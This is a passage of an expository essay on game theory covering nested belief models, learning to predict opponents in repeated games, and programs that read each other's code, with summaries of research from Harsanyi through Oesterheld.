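A player in a one-off guessing game can reduce everyone else to a single number, but in a longer interaction the opponent also sees what the player does and changes its mind. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends a standard planning method, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), to cover this. A POMDP describes one agent acting over time in a world it can't fully observe. The agent gives each possible state of the world a probability, revises the probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions by their expected long-run payoff.

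In an interactive POMDP, the agent is also uncertain about which model of the other agent is correct. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) builds up the possibilities one level at a time:

*IS*₀ = *S*
*IS*ₗ = *S* × *M*ₗ₋₁

Here *S* is the set of physical states and *M*ₗ₋₁ is the set of possible models of the other agent at the level below. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent has joint beliefs about the physical world and the possible models of a level-0 agent, and each model includes that agent's beliefs and goals. A level-2 agent therefore has beliefs about a level-1 agent's beliefs about a level-0 agent's beliefs.

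The agent solves the stack from the bottom:

1. It solves an ordinary planning problem for each level-0 model, which shows how likely that model is to take each action.
2. It uses these actions as the forecasts for each level-1 model, and solves that model's planning problem.
3. It continues upwards until it reaches its own level.

Whenever the other agent acts, the planner raises the probability of the models under which that action was likely. It also updates the beliefs inside each model, because the other agent has been watching too.

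The number of planning problems can grow very quickly with depth. Suppose every agent in the stack considers ten models of the other, and no two agents share a model. A level-1 agent then has 10 planning problems to solve before its own, a level-2 agent has 110, and a level-3 agent has 1,110. Exact solutions are infeasible except in the simplest settings, according to *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs* (Perez Barrenechea, 2007). A planner needs to predict only what the other agent will do, so Doshi and colleagues save work by grouping models that are likely to behave alike and keeping a few representatives of each group.

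### Noticing a deeper opponent

In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated what a deeper agent can do to a shallower one. In their main example, a sender has one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered; otherwise, both get nothing.

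The receiver is a level-1 player that knows of three kinds of level-0 sender. (Alon and colleagues number levels from −1, so they call this receiver level 0.) One kind makes offers at random. The other two are self-interested and want to keep at least 0.1 and 0.5 of the unit, respectively, so they start with offers near zero and raise them if the receiver refuses. The receiver handles all three well. It refuses low offers from a self-interested sender to push them up, and accepts anything from a random sender, since refusing wouldn't affect the next offer.

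A level-2 sender can simulate all this. It opens with a generous offer, which a self-interested level-0 sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. Every sequence of offers is equally likely from a random sender, so a run of low offers doesn't make the receiver suspicious. On average, the level-2 senders kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much they wanted to keep.

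Alon and colleagues argue that the receiver can't generally understand a deeper opponent, because it would have to model itself from outside the hierarchy. But a shallow player can still predict what a deeper one does. If a level-1 player in the guessing game is told that the others usually guess 15, it can guess 10 without knowing why they guess 15.

Their solution likewise lets the receiver detect that something is wrong without working out what. The receiver compares the game so far with what it would expect from each sender it knows, using two checks:

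- **Typical behaviour.** For a random sender, it compares how often each offer has appeared with how often it should have. For senders whose offers depend on earlier rounds, it simulates many games, compresses the records with an ordinary file-compression program, and checks whether the real record compresses about as well.
- **Expected earnings.** It checks whether its total earnings are within the range it would expect with that sender.

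The receiver permanently rules out any sender that fails either check. Once it has ruled out all three, it stops accepting offers for the rest of the game, even though this costs it money too.

This threat works because the deeper sender can predict it. To avoid setting off the alarm, the level-2 sender has to vary its offers and pay the receiver enough to pass the earnings check, which narrows the gap between them. When the checks are strict, a sender that wants to keep half the money prefers not to comply with them. In a zero-sum game, the receiver instead falls back on the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, which protects it as Moriarty's mixed strategy protected him.

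Strict checks also cause false alarms. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, with 50 simulations of each, and found that the strictest ones made the receiver reject senders whose offers really were random. They also accept that a deeper agent can exploit the checks too. The checks limit how much the deeper agent can take, but don't put the two agents on equal terms.

### Types: the whole stack at once

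In 1967 John Harsanyi introduced a way to describe an infinite stack of beliefs without writing out its levels. He gave each player a type, which specifies what the player wants and how likely the player thinks each type of opponent is. Since the opponent's types include beliefs about the player's types, a short list can cover every level. Here are four types for matching pennies:

| Type | Is sure the other player is | Expects the other to show | So shows |
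|---|---|---|---|
| **Even 1** | Odd 1 | heads | heads |
| **Odd 1** | Even 2 | tails | heads |
| **Even 2** | Odd 2 | tails | tails |
| **Odd 2** | Even 1 | heads | tails |

Even 1 expects Odd to play heads because it thinks Odd expects Even to play tails. We can go down the second column for as many more levels as we like, returning to Even 1 after four steps. Each type can refer to another by name, so no type has to contain a copy of another.

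All four types best-respond to their beliefs and are sure, at every level, that their opponent does too, but in every pairing one player is wrong. If Even 1 meets Odd 1, both show heads, so Even has predicted Odd correctly and Odd is mistaken about both Even's coin and Even's type. A type can therefore include beliefs at every level and still be wrong about the opponent. Brandenburger and Keisler give a similar example in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*.

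Four types cover only a few of the beliefs that players might have. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a set of types that covers all of them, given some technical conditions. Let *X* be the set of basic facts that the players are unsure about, such as the payoffs. A first-level belief gives probabilities to the facts in *X*. A second-level belief gives probabilities to combinations of these facts and the other player's first-level beliefs, and so on. Mertens and Zamir kept only the stacks whose levels agree with each other, so that, for example, the chance of a given payoff is the same at the first level as at the second. If *T* is the set of all such stacks, then

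*T* ≅ Δ(*X* × *T*)

where Δ stands for the set of probability distributions and ≅ means that the members of the two sets pair off exactly. Each infinite stack is thus equivalent to a single probability distribution over the basic facts and the other player's stack. Once a player has beliefs at every finite level, there is nothing left for a further level to add.

The construction allows only suitably well-behaved probability distributions as beliefs, and there are no more of these than there are types. If every subset of the other player's types counted as a possible belief, there would be too many beliefs for the types to hold, because Georg Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members. Brandenburger and Keisler stress that positive results of this kind depend on such restrictions, and they cite proofs that no all-inclusive model exists for some other kinds of belief, such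 as knowledge.

### A belief that Ann can't have

Brandenburger and Keisler show that some restriction is unavoidable, even if the players think only about statements they can write down in ordinary logic. Their argument starts from this sentence:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

An assumption here is a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. If Ann rules out only that Bob will show tails, she assumes that he will show heads. She also believes that he will show heads or tails, but she doesn't assume it, because it is weaker than her strongest belief.

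If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then what she takes Bob to assume about her is true, so she shouldn't believe that it is wrong. If she doesn't, then what she takes Bob to assume about her is false, so she should believe that it is wrong. Either way there is a contradiction, so Ann can't have the belief that the sentence describes.

This version relies on Ann knowing her own beliefs, but the formal proof needs only her beliefs about Bob and his about her. It treats each state Ann might be in as a separate Ann, and likewise for Bob. Let *D* be true of an Ann if none of the Bobs she considers possible considers her possible. Suppose that some Ann believes that Bob assumes *D*. Then each Bob she considers possible regards as possible all the Anns of whom *D* is true, and no others.

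1. If *D* is true of her, any Bob she considers possible must consider her possible as well. But *D* requires him to rule her out.
2. If *D* is false of her, some Bob she considers possible doesn't rule her out. But he considers possible only Anns of whom *D* is true, so *D* must be true of her.

*D* has the same role here as the program that did the opposite of its forecast. *D* applies a model to itself through the other player, then reverses the result.

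Brandenburger and Keisler use this to prove that every model of the two players' beliefs has a hole, a statement that is true of one player in some state but that the other player can never assume. This holds whenever the players can use first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". A short list of statements, some as simple as "Bob rules out nothing", always contains at least one hole.

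The theorem doesn't conflict with Mertens and Zamir's construction, because the hole can be in a belief that the construction isn't guaranteed to include. Brandenburger and Keisler find that models without holes exist if players only have to be able to believe each statement, instead of assuming it, if only one player needs the full range of assumptions, or if the players' language has no "not". In the last case, Ann can say that she considers possible a Bob who doesn't rule her out, but she can't say the opposite, which is *D*. To build these last models, Brandenburger and Keisler restrict the sets of states that a player can assume, much as Mertens and Zamir restrict the allowed probabilities, and *D* falls outside the restriction.

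The theorem matters most to theorists who want a model containing every possible belief. Brandenburger and Keisler mention two analyses that rely on this kind of completeness to justify backward induction, the method of reasoning back from the last move of a game. Holmes can choose a station without assuming *D*, so the theorem matters much less to him.

### When the whole stack gives no answer

Even with beliefs at every level, a player may be unable to work out what to do. Hu and Kaneko (2014), in *Undecidability arising from Prediction/Decision Making in an Interdependent Situation*, study two players who choose definite actions without randomizing. Each player accepts three conditions for an action to be a good decision:

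- It is a best response to every action that the player predicts the other might choose.
- The player has at least one such prediction.
- The other player can predict the decision correctly.

Each player also believes that the other uses the same conditions, that the other believes this of them, and so on forever. At every level, they also have beliefs about each other's payoffs. Hu and Kaneko ask whether a player can prove, for each available action, either that it is a good decision or that it isn't.

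The answer depends on whether the game's equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that the players always end up in an equilibrium when each independently picks an action from any equilibrium. If they are, a player can prove whether each action is good. Hu (2014), in *Prediction/Decision Making in Epistemic Logic*, gives an example with three actions for each player, in which one corner of the payoff table is a game of matching pennies and the only equilibrium lies outside it. The player can prove that the equilibrium action is good and that the other two are not. In matching pennies itself, a player can prove that neither heads nor tails is good, and so has a reason to try something else, such as tossing the coin.

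The dropped telephone call is different because it has one equilibrium for each person who might ring back. If the two people pick their actions from different equilibria, both ring or both wait, so the equilibria aren't interchangeable. The caller can't prove whether or not ringing back is a good decision. Hu and Kaneko's own example is the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities.

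The proof compares two consistent stories about the call. In the first, ringing is good for the caller and waiting is good for the other person, and both predict this correctly. In the second, the roles are reversed. Both stories satisfy all the players' beliefs, at every level. Anything that follows from those beliefs must be true in both stories, but ringing is good for the caller in only one of them. So neither "ringing is good" nor "ringing is not good" follows from the beliefs.

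The result has the same form as Gödel's incompleteness theorem, though Hu and Kaneko say it is much simpler and comes mainly from the conflict between the players' payoffs and the fact that they choose independently. The infinite stack still matters, because the question becomes decidable if the reasoning stops at a finite depth. For example, a level-1 caller who expects the other person to wait will always ring back, although the call will fail if the other person has reasoned in the same way.

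This is consistent with Mertens and Zamir's construction, which includes one type of caller who expects the other person to wait and another who expects the other person to ring. A caller of either type knows what to do. Hu and Kaneko's caller has to derive such an expectation from the payoffs and both players' rationality, which don't favour either expectation.

Hu and Kaneko add that the caller may never notice the problem, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that there isn't one, and so might not realize that the two of them need to communicate. But this is true only of a caller who can't study the reasoning from outside, as Hu and Kaneko do. Brandenburger and Keisler argue that players should have the same tools as the theorists who study them, unless there is a reason to give theorists a special position. A caller with those tools could follow the proof, see that further thought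 won't settle who should ring, and agree on a rule before the next call.

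## Learning to predict an opponent who is also learning

If the same two people's phone call drops every week, they may not need to agree on who calls back. The caller can notice that the other person usually does, and start waiting. Experience then lets them predict each other, which neither could do from the payoffs.

Learning about people is harder than learning about planets because people are learning too. *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2007) describes this problem with two players, Even and Odd. Even acts on what it has learned about Odd, and Odd may change its behavior in response. Even's attempt to learn about Odd can therefore make what it learned out of date. The same is true of Odd's attempt to learn about Even.

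### The grain of truth

Economists study this loop in repeated games, in which the same players play the same game round after round and see all the earlier actions. A strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history. "Copy what the other player did last time" is one example. Each player also has a discount factor between 0 and 1, which measures how much the next round's payoff counts compared with this round's. A completely short-sighted player has a discount factor of 0.

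A Bayesian player starts with a prior belief that assigns probabilities to the strategies the opponent might be using. After each round, the player revises these probabilities based on what the opponent did, as the planner with nested models does, and best-responds to the resulting forecast.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players can learn to predict opponents who are also learning. Suppose each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the opponents are actually using, a condition known as the grain of truth. The players' forecasts of future play then become accurate, and their play comes very close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They need to know their own payoffs but not their opponents'.

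A tiny grain is enough, as a simple example shows. Suppose Odd follows a rule that involves no chance, and Even initially gives this rule a probability of one in a million. The probability that Even's prior gives to Odd's actions so far is then always at least one in a million, because the true rule alone contributes that much. Each time Odd takes an action that Even gave a probability of one half or less, this probability at least halves. Twenty halvings would take it below one in a million, so this can happen at most 19 times, however long they play.

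A player who correctly predicts what happens can still be wrong about what would have happened if they had acted differently. For example, a player who never tests a threat doesn't learn whether it was a bluff. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) therefore restates the theorem in two steps. The players first approach a subjective equilibrium, in which each best-responds to beliefs that fit what happens. A result by Kalai and Lehrer then links this to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

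Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) also discusses it. Each player believes that the other will either cooperate forever or switch at some round to defecting for good, and will respond to any defection by defecting for good. Once somebody has defected, the best response is to keep defecting. Before that, a player who is fairly sure that the other will defect in round 50 may do best to defect in round 49. Either way, the best response is a strategy that the opponent already considered possible, so each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

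### When each player sees a coin

Learning is harder in matching pennies. Suppose Even and Odd each believe that the other is tossing a biased coin, with a fixed chance of heads that they don't know. Neither rules out any bias, so if either of them really were tossing a coin, the other would eventually learn its odds.

For a convenient family of priors, the forecast is just the proportion of heads so far, with a few imaginary tosses added at the start. Best-responding to such forecasts is called fictitious play. Suppose Even starts as if Odd had already shown 1.5 heads and 2 tails, and Odd starts as if Even had shown 2 heads and 1.5 tails. If each goes for the face with the higher expected payoff, the first eight rounds go as follows:

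| Round | Even's forecast that Odd shows heads | Odd shows | Odd's forecast that Even shows heads | Even shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 43% | tails | 57% | tails |
| **2** | 33% | heads | 44% | tails |
| **3** | 45% | heads | 36% | tails |
| **4** | 54% | heads | 31% | heads |
| **5** | 60% | heads | 40% | heads |
| **6** | 65% | heads | 47% | heads |
| **7** | 68% | tails | 53% | heads |
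| **8** | 62% | tails | 57% | heads |

Neither player ever chooses at random, because each shows a definite face whenever the forecast differs from exactly 50%, and with these starting numbers it always does. The forecasts eventually settle near 50%, but the history determines each action, so the correct forecast is always 0% or 100% and the players remain about 50 points off. More data won't help, because every hypothesis they compare treats the opponent's choices as coin tosses.

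*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) proves a general result about this kind of failure. In many repeated games, if players optimize against sufficiently diverse beliefs, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain wouldn't be played. The players in the coin example make the same mistake as level-k players. Nachbar remarks that it is as though each were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

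A player can try to remedy this by considering more strategies, but can't consider them all, because a repeated game has uncountably many strategies and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many. The question is then whether the players can leave out only strategies that nobody will use.

### Wide beliefs against optimal play

Nachbar's later version, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005), says when they can't. It starts from the set of strategies that each player thinks the other might use, and considers three conditions:

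- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from these sets, each comes to forecast the other's next action accurately, except in a vanishing share of rounds.
- **Caution and symmetry.** A player who considers a strategy possible also considers simple variants of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. If the strategy randomizes, the player also considers a related one that doesn't. Both players consider the same kinds of strategy.
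- **Consistency.** Each player has a best response among the strategies that the other considers possible.

For a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy all three. A small example shows the conflict. Suppose Even and Odd each think that the other will either always show heads or always show tails, and so expect to learn which after one round. From the second round on, Even's best response is then to copy Odd's first coin, and Odd's is to show the opposite of Even's first coin. If their coins match in the first round, Odd switches in the second, and if they differ, Even switches. Either way, one player does something that the other thought impossible.

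The general proof for matching pennies uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin":

1. Take any strategy without randomness that Odd thinks Even might use.
2. By caution and symmetry, Even thinks Odd might be using its evil twin, which works out what Even's strategy will show and then shows the opposite.
3. Against the twin, Even would lose every round. By learnability, Even would come to expect this.
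4. Even could average 0 by tossing a fair coin instead, so the original strategy would no longer be a best response.

This works for any such strategy, so Odd hasn't anticipated any of Even's best responses. Strategies that randomize need an extra step, which the condition about related strategies provides.

The evil twin does what the contrary program *D* did to its predictor, and the same argument applies to players that are programs. Suppose Even and Odd each assign some probability to every strategy that a program could carry out. These beliefs are learnable, cautious and symmetric, so they can't be consistent. This means that any best response to them is a strategy that no program can carry out.

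The players' patience matters in some games. If they are sufficiently short-sighted, the theorem applies whenever neither has an action that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. It applies to players of any patience when both can guarantee themselves more by randomizing than by any definite action. Moriarty's game meets this second condition, since he can guarantee himself 40 by randomizing but only 0 by committing to a station, and Holmes can also guarantee himself more by randomizing. The prisoner's dilemma meets neither condition, which is why the theorem doesn't apply to Kalai and Lehrer's example.

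Nachbar proved that the conflict remains even if players only come close to optimizing. The theorem still allows players to learn and optimize successfully in these games, but only if they started with beliefs that already favoured some strategies over their simple variants. Nachbar describes this as building a kind of equilibrium assumption into the beliefs, which is awkward for anyone hoping to use learning to explain how players reach equilibrium.

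Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that the learnability requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only what an optimizing opponent would do, not every strategy they consider possible. With this weaker requirement, beliefs can be consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. This reply is persuasive when the evil twin is a strategy that no sensible opponent would use, but less so in matching pennies, where the twin of a definite strategy is Odd's best response to it.

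Wyeth and colleagues construct a broad set of strategies that contains its own best responses, but their players rely on a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests instead letting an agent's model of its opponent be partial. For example, Even might be confident that Odd always shows heads after two tails, without assigning probabilities to what Odd does the rest of the time.

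### Pennies for ice cream

Nachbar's theorem concerns Bayesian players. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that for one class of games, no method of learning, Bayesian or otherwise, lets rational players predict each other.

Their example is matching pennies with unusual prizes. If the loser always pays the winner a dollar, and a dollar matters equally to both, this is the ordinary game, and each player can work out the other's equilibrium odds. Foster and Young replace the dollar with these prizes:

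| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | Odd buys Even an ice cream cone | Even buys Odd a Coke |
| **Even shows tails** | Even buys Odd a bag of chips | Odd buys Even a milk shake |

Even and Odd play once a day. Their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize or minds paying for it, so neither can calculate the equilibrium. Even's equilibrium odds, for example, have to make Odd indifferent between heads and tails, so they depend on Odd's tastes.

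Suppose for now that both players are short-sighted, and that the first ten rounds went like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Even** | H | T | T | H | H | H | T | H | T | H | ? |
| **Odd** | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | ? |

Odd has alternated from the start, and Even has won the last five rounds. The pattern suggests that Odd will show tails next, so Even chooses tails. But if Odd is good at predicting Even, Odd expects tails and shows heads, so Even's forecast is wrong.

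The same thing happens whatever the pattern. A player with a confident forecast takes a definite action, which a good predictor would foresee. But the two players can't both foresee each other's coins and act on their predictions. So if both are predicting well, at least one must be randomizing, and the other must be estimating the odds roughly correctly.

A perfectly rational player randomizes only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If there is any difference, however slight, the player takes the better one every time. Foster and Young suppose that the ten rounds lead Odd to forecast heads from Even with a probability of 0.127. Writing *u* for the value that Odd puts on an outcome, Odd is indifferent only if

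0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink Coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake)

Nothing in the game makes the two sides equal. Odd's tastes were fixed before the first round. Odd's forecast depends on the history and Odd's initial beliefs, but not on how much Odd likes chips, because Odd's liking for chips is not evidence of anything about Even that Even could act on.

After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, just over a million, so Odd has at most that many possible forecasts. Given Odd's other tastes, each forecast makes Odd indifferent only if Odd values a bag of chips at one exact amount. If that value could have been any number in some range, the probability that it equals one of these amounts is zero. The same is true after any number of rounds, and for Even. So neither player ever randomizes, and in every round at least one player's forecast is badly wrong.

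### Why patience doesn't help

James Jordan had used an argument of this kind in 1993 to show that short-sighted players effectively can't learn a mixed equilibrium, whatever their beliefs. Players who care about the future can also experiment, watch for long patterns or settle into a routine that both can predict, but Foster and Young showed that in some games even these options aren't enough.

The theorem begins with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability, as in matching pennies. Before play starts, each payoff shifts by a small random amount between −λ/2 and λ/2, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Both players know the distribution but see only their own payoffs. They are perfectly rational, may have any discount factors below 1, and may forecast each other by any method that uses only the actions they have observed.

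A player learns to predict if the average squared error of the forecasts goes to zero:

(1/*T*) Σ (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)² → 0

where *p*ₜ is the forecast probability of an action in round *t*, *q*ₜ is the probability with which the opponent actually takes it, and the sum runs over the first *T* rounds. This allows for bad forecasts as long as they become rare enough. Foster and Young proved that if λ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play fails to come close to equilibrium. "Almost all" here means all except a set of payoffs with probability zero.

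The proof for patient players has to exclude predictable routines. Suppose, for contradiction, that both players do learn to predict:

1. By tossing a fair coin in every round, each player can guarantee an average payoff of about 0. The payoffs nearly sum to zero and both forecasts are nearly right, so neither player can expect much more than 0 either.
2. If Odd were 90% sure of Even's next coin, Odd could expect about 0.8 from that round and then toss a coin forever. This would beat an overall expectation of about 0. So neither player can be that predictable, and both must be randomizing.
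3. The same reasoning applies for many rounds in a row. Throughout such a stretch, Even must be indifferent between showing only heads and showing only tails.
4. If we gradually raise Even's payoffs for showing heads, the advantage of heads rises steadily, so it is exactly zero for at most one value. The probability that Even's payoffs have that value is zero.

When payoff uncertainty is small, the game stays close to zero-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two patient players can both gain from a predictable routine of cooperation, so neither wants to break it. Foster and Young extend the result to any finite game whose payoffs receive normally distributed errors of any size, but for these games they claim only that learning fails with some positive probability, which could be very small.

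Better initial beliefs don't solve the problem. Suppose Odd knows the full distribution of tastes that Even might have, and correctly works out after every round which are still likely. Jordan found that such forecasts approach an equilibrium, but they are averages over all the Evens Odd might face. If half of these would certainly show heads and the other half tails, the correct forecast for the group is a 50% chance of heads, which is wrong by 50 percentage points for each individual Even.

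The theorem's weakness as an account of real players is that it assumes perfect rationality. The proof requires a player who prefers heads by even a billionth of a cent to show heads every time. The theorem also does not cover players who have other evidence, such as a casual conversation.

### What an onlooker sees

Foster and Young point out that average behaviour can approach an equilibrium even if the players never use equilibrium strategies or learn to predict each other. In the fictitious play in the earlier table, both players would show heads about half the time over several thousand rounds, and an onlooker who counted the coins might conclude that they had learned the equilibrium.

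Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies produced by fictitious play approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, as *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) recounts. Lloyd Shapley later showed that this isn't true of all other games.

Low average regret is a weaker standard that can be met more widely. A player's regret is the total payoff they would have got by playing the best single action in every round, chosen with hindsight, minus the total payoff they actually got. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that if all players keep their average regret close to zero, the frequencies of their joint actions approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action beforehand.

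Players can meet this standard while missing a pattern they could exploit. Suppose Even and Odd cycle through the four outcomes of matching pennies in the same order forever. Both average 0, and showing the same side every time would also have averaged 0, so neither has regret. Yet a player who noticed the cycle could predict the other's coin and win every round.

### Players who settle for nearly optimal

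Real players don't always choose the better of two almost equal options. Suppose Odd expects heads to be worth 0.02 more than tails, with a typical prize worth about 1. A perfectly rational Odd always shows heads. If Odd instead shows heads 55% of the time, Odd gives up an average of 0.45 × 0.02, or 0.009, per round, and Even can correctly forecast a 55% chance of heads.

If players' choice probabilities change gradually with the difference in payoffs, they can randomize without an exact tie. Their responses are then continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem some pair of forecasts stays true when both players act on them. The contrary electorate became predictable in the same way once its voters had slightly different tipping points. But such a pair of forecasts is useful only if the players can find it.

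Foster and Young, in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), gave them a way to search:

1. Each player adopts a hypothesis about the other's strategy and plays a nearly optimal response to it.
2. From time to time, the player checks whether the hypothesis makes the opponent's recent actions too improbable.
3. If it does, the player drops it and picks another at random. Otherwise the player keeps it.

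A wrong hypothesis tends to fail a test eventually. Replacing it changes the player's behaviour, which may make the opponent's hypothesis fail too. The players keep replacing hypotheses until both happen to hold ones that are nearly right given how each responds. These usually pass their tests, so the players keep them for a long time. For any ε > 0, there are settings under which the players' strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time. Players whose best response depends on what the opponent does also learn to predict the opponent to within ε.

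Nachbar's theorem also covers players who only nearly optimize, so near-optimal play alone wouldn't have let hypothesis testers escape it. They escape it because they aren't Bayesian. A Bayesian player who starts out certain that Odd is tossing a coin can never give up that belief, even after watching Odd alternate for a thousand rounds. A hypothesis tester who allows for other kinds of strategy can reject the coin hypothesis and try another.

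The method can be very slow. Suppose each player considers 11 possible probabilities of heads, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and only one pair is consistent. If both players draw new hypotheses at random after each failed test, they need 121 draws on average to find that pair. At 1,000 rounds per test, this takes about 121,000 rounds. If ten players must each draw the right one of 11 hypotheses at the same time, the average rises to about 26 billion draws. A result like this shows that players can learn, but not that they would do so within a lifetime.

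In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell studied a broad class of learning rules that are smoother than random search. Players using these rules adjust steadily and without randomness in response to past frequencies of play, and they ignore each other's payoffs. The two found that no such rule leads those frequencies to an equilibrium in every finite two-player game.

*Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) describes a way of learning without a model of the opponent. Each player uses a mixed strategy for a while and occasionally experiments with other actions. If one of these would have given a noticeably higher payoff, the player usually picks a new mixed strategy at random. Otherwise the player keeps the current one. The players never observe each other's actions or payoffs, and need not know that they have an opponent. In any finite two-player game, their round-by-round behaviour can still be made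 as close to equilibrium as we like most of the time. Near-equilibrium play is therefore poor evidence that either player has a model of the other.

Where a game has several equilibria, the search procedure can also affect which one the players reach. In Yang and Wu's *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (2025), players drop a belief when it fails a test, and sometimes at random to explore. They explore less when their payoffs are high. Play converges to a narrower selection within a set of approximate equilibria. Such a rule would make the two people on the telephone less likely to abandon an arrangement that was already getting them reconnected.

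## Players that read each other's programs

Foster and Young's hypothesis testers may need thousands of rounds to learn about each other. Programs could avoid this delay if each could read the other's code before acting. Even then, a program might not be able to predict what the other will do, especially if the other's code tells it to read the first program's code.

In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore studied games between programs of this kind. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes his view that a rational player should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. Such a player can't assume that everyone reasons as it does, so it has to predict whatever program it meets. Binmore argued that a program that does this without error must sometimes calculate forever. It might meet the contrary program *D*, for example, and it can avoid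 a mistake about *D* only by never finishing.

Luca Anderlini and David Canning later proved that no program can be optimal in this setting. The prisoner's dilemma gives a simple example. Even's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Odd cooperates | Odd defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Even cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Even defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

For any program *M* that Even might use, Odd could use a program that defects when it reads the exact text of *M* and cooperates otherwise. *M* then earns at most 1, even if it predicts Odd perfectly, while any program with different text that always defects earns 3.

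In a repeated game, a player may be unable to compute a best response even to one program whose text it knows. Suppose Even cares only about its average payoff in the long run, and Odd's program works as follows:

1. It cooperates in every round, but treats Even's actions in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as answers to questions. Cooperating means 0 and defecting means 1.
2. Question *n* concerns the *n*th program in a list of all programs. Even must give an answer that differs from what this program outputs when it receives the number *n*.
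3. Odd keeps running these programs in the background. If one of them turns out to match Even's answer, or if Even defects in any other round, Odd defects forever.

The questions become so rare that Even can average 2 by never giving a matching answer. But if a program works out Even's answers, it is on the list too, perhaps as number 500. Its answer to question 500 is then the output of program 500, which is itself, so the two match. Odd eventually finds this out, and Even's average falls to 1 at most. So no program can carry out Even's best response. Vicki Knoblauch published a result of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1994, and Nachbar and William Zame extended it in 1996 to players who discount the future.

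### Two programs that wait for each other

These limits concern programs that have to cope with every opponent. Two programs can also get stuck while trying to cooperate. Suppose Even's program runs Odd's program and then copies its action, and Odd's program does the same with Even's. Even starts a copy of Odd, which starts a copy of Even, and so on. If starting a copy takes one step, the running times would have to satisfy

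*T*(Even) ≥ *T*(Odd) + 1
*T*(Odd) ≥ *T*(Even) + 1

Together these give *T*(Even) ≥ *T*(Even) + 2, which no finite number satisfies. This is the same time argument as the one against exact self-simulation, except that the loop here passes through a second program.

The simplest solution is to compare the programs' texts instead of running them. A program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. It can obtain its own text as *D* did. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. If Odd switches to any other program, Even's CliqueBot defects, and Odd earns at most 1. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair like this a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program. McAfee and Howard had described the same program in the 1980s.

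CliqueBot doesn't have to predict its opponent because it only has to recognize itself, so it can't cooperate with anything else. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two copies will both defect if one has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

### Copying the opponent, with a random stop

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) keeps the simulation but gives it a way to end. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result.

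Suppose two such programs play each other with ε = 0.05. Each program has a 5% chance of stopping the chain, so the chain contains 1/0.05 = 20 programs on average. It exceeds 100 programs about 0.6% of the time. The last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies its action, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated game that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. He also turns other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way.

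This works whatever language the opponent uses. The cost is that a program that always defects will catch it cooperating 5% of the time. That isn't enough to make defection pay. If Odd defects with probability *d*, Even cooperates with probability 1 − 0.95*d*, and Odd's expected payoff is

2(1 − 0.95*d*) + *d* = 2 − 0.9*d*

Odd does best by never defecting, and earns only 1.1 by always defecting.

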